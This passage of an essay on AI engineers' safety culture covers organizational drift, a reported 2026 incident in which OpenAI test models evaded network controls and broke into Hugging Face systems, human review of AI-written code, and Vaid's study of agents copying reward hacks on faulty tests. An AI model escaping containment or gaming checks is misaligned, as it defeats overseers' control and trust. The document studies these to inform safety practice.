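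An engineer who spends a month testing whether a model deceives its users' monitors might therefore look serious to Hubinger and distracted to Kroll. Practice could still teach skills that both would value, such as noticing an anomaly, stopping a test and reporting the anomaly to a release manager. Researchers could also measure how much time engineers spend on hazards and what delays they accept, without deciding which hazard matters most.

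Fear should have less effect on staff who can easily find another job. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts can choose their employer and do move based on how seriously they think a company takes safety. This applies much less to an engineer whose visa depends on her job.

Making it easy for engineers to leave could also make some companies less safe. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 engineers take safety seriously, and half of those 30 leave for a more careful rival. The share falls from 30 percent to 18 percent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The company also loses the people most likely to object to its next release.

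Appointing an official critic may not replace them. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw the objections as a formality.

### Findings that are doubtful

The call centre workers who met a scholarship student raised more money afterwards. An AI engineer could meet someone a chatbot has harmed, but not the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. She can most easily meet satisfied users, who may make her more eager to release the next model. The "sticky stories" about a practitioner's own product are a more promising substitute, since they don't require a real victim and the researchers tested them on people who build AI.

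The injury correlations are a poor guide for a different reason. Many of them describe workers whose caution protects their own bodies, as a roofer's harness protects him whatever other roofers do. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the AI engineer too, but this gives her a weaker reason to be careful, because an extra week of testing may reduce the total risk from AI only slightly, while she alone faces the consequences of annoying her manager.

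### The argument from past disasters

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for transfer in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, arguing that the organizational causes of past disasters are already present at AI companies. Their examples are Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Staff at the plant had long handled small anomalies with informal workarounds. In the accident, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators faced confusing readings and misjudged what the reactor was doing.

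Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in these cases and look for each one in AI:

- Production pressure: competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who want to wait have to prove that a release is dangerous.
- False assurance from prior success: each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards.
- Structural secrecy: the division of work keeps a warning from reaching the people who could act on it.
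- Erosion of independent oversight: AI companies define, carry out and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs for the regulator.

A company may complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because people can come to accept greater risks while following the procedures. Before the Challenger accident, for example, NASA's managers accepted damage to the O-rings through formal reviews.

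The evidence that these mechanisms operate in AI is uneven. Barkett and colleagues mostly cite general writing about AI races, including a 2014 book and a 2016 mathematical model, to show that the burden of proof has reversed. They don't cite a record of an actual launch decision like the one for Challenger. Their evidence for structural secrecy relies heavily on researchers who resigned and may not be typical. "Erosion" also seems the wrong word for AI oversight, because it was never strong and laws such as SB 53 have recently increased it. However, the self-checking is well documented, and the point about prior success is sound wherever accidents are rare.

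Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider range of disasters, including Chernobyl and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They list six lessons that they think the AI industry hasn't learned: organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators or users. The lesson about components adds the most to the four mechanisms. A safety test of a model covers only one component of the system it will be used in. The model may answer every test question safely and still do damage once someone gives it internet access and a password.

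Both arguments are based on organizations that failed. Suppose three of 100 drifting organizations have a disaster, compared with one of 100 careful organizations. Investigators would find drift in three of the four disasters, but 97 of the drifting organizations would have had no disaster. In this example, drift triples the risk, so it is well worth preventing, but it is a poor way to predict which organization will fail next.

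Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it more likely that AI companies drift too. But if drift is so common, most organizations that drift presumably avoid catastrophe, and other factors must help determine which ones suffer one.

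Barkett and colleagues concede that the AI field is much more aware of its own dangers than NASA and Boeing were at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain. Coxon's description of Anthropic supports that doubt, since he thought its staff understood the risks and raced anyway.

They also propose looking for drift before a disaster by comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety findings. Revisions that loosen the rules and follow competitors' moves would suggest drift. Axios reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

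This fits the prediction of drift, but the reviewers may grade harshly, and someone still needs to compare the dates of the changes with those of rivals' launches and new safety results. Even that comparison may not show what caused a change, because a rival's launch can also reveal something new about what models can do. A revision a week later could be a response to either the competition or the evidence.

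### Whether the incidents of 2026 work as warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

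Hugging Face suffered a real break-in, but the incident was a near miss compared with what a similar escape could do to a hospital or a power grid. A near miss can make engineers more careful, or it can reassure them that even an escape does limited damage.

OpenAI's response suggests it took the incident as a warning. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and an important moment for AI safety (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The company paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Its plans include stronger network protections, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and a more centralized response to incidents (OpenAI, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

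More reassuringly, the same technical report says that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. An engineer could conclude from this that the danger was confined to an unusual test, or equally that the company had run a highly capable model without its usual protections. The near-miss experiments suggest that which conclusion she draws would affect how careful she is later.

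Two days after the report came out, OpenAI began training a much more powerful model. Outsiders can't tell from the date alone whether the new protections were working by then. If they were, the company may have learned what it needed to; otherwise, the incident changed its schedule more than its practices.

Engineers' responses to smaller problems would be better evidence. OpenAI could count how often its engineers stop a test because they can't confirm that a model is isolated, and compare the counts one month and one year after the incident. A strong reaction in the first month might fade, as demand for insurance does after a flood.

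Engineers at other companies might learn even more from the incident, just as heart surgeons learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their own. But they need details to do so. In July, executives elsewhere in the industry pressed OpenAI to release them, and on August 26 the company and two independent firms published technical reports. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

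### Engineers as reviewers of AI work

Most of the older research is about people who design, build or operate things themselves, but engineers at frontier developers increasingly tell AI agents what to build and check the result. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers have eight times as much code to check and no more time to check it, they can spend only an eighth as long on each line.

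Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is a substantial improvement on human checking alone, but would have missed the rest.

According to the publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic for now expects its engineers to understand every line an agent writes. Practice in the industry may be looser. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These remarks can't show how common the problem is, and neither company publishes figures on how well its staff understand the code.

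The best measurements come from an ordinary software company whose technology chief had ordered engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers as they came to label about 90 percent of their pull requests (proposed code changes) as AI-written. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

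The number of pull requests roughly tripled. Reviewers hadn't become lazy, since they commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many now had no human review.

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. This is reassuring about everyday faults but less so about system safety, because the reversal rate, like the injury rate at Texas City, mainly reflects common problems and could stay low while a rare, serious one goes unnoticed.

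Research on public code gives a more mixed picture. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61 percent of AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. But within the same projects, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of AI-written changes and 31 percent of human-written ones. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on human-written ones.

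Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written code less than human-written code and were more likely to withhold approval if they still had doubts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites some behavioural support for this, an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. That figure covers only changes that somebody reviewed, so engineers may be stricter with the AI-written code they read while letting more of it through unread.

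Automation affects how well the findings about role carry over. Several students in the first password experiment expected someone else to check the code in a real company. An engineer whose employer runs an automated reviewer on every change has even more reason to expect this. Kroll and colleagues warn that people are poor backups for automation because their attention fades when they aren't in control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim. An engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written changes could likewise be blamed for faults she had little chance of finding.

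She may also lose the knowledge she needs to find them. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

Accountability might help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully. They propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on the work has to wait. The auditors wouldn't need to check everything. If staff didn't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of those projects.

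Such audits would combine a clear assignment with a consequence that a manager can't ignore. But no frontier developer has tried them, and staff might learn to give good explanations of code they had barely examined.

### AI agents that copy cheating

The agents that engineers supervise can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. He gave AI agents programming problems that each included a wrong test, which correct code would always fail. He told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

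In one experiment, agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

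The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. When an honest agent warned the team in a chat message, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 percent cheated if the record already showed it as accepted.

Vaid's experiments had no human participants, so they aren't evidence about people, even though the agents behaved much like a human team learning from what its supervisor tolerates. He used research on human conformity to predict what the agents would do, but a correct prediction doesn't show that they did it for human reasons. He also offers the simpler explanation that the record showed the agents a method that worked. An engineer who copies a colleague's shortcut may be tired, afraid of her manager or anxious to fit in, and the experiments didn't test any of these causes.

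The sample is also much less varied than its size suggests. Of the 20,111 agents Vaid counted, 16,129 were sessions of a single OpenAI model, which is more like questioning one person thousands of times than thousands of people. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, so the copying depends on the model, perhaps because of how its developer trained it.

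The results matter to engineers because engineers usually decide what an automated check accepts. A careless check used to let through one colleague's shortcut at a time, but now hundreds of agents can see it accept a shortcut. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before then. An engineer could also repair the faulty test before the agents start, so that code written without shortcuts would pass.
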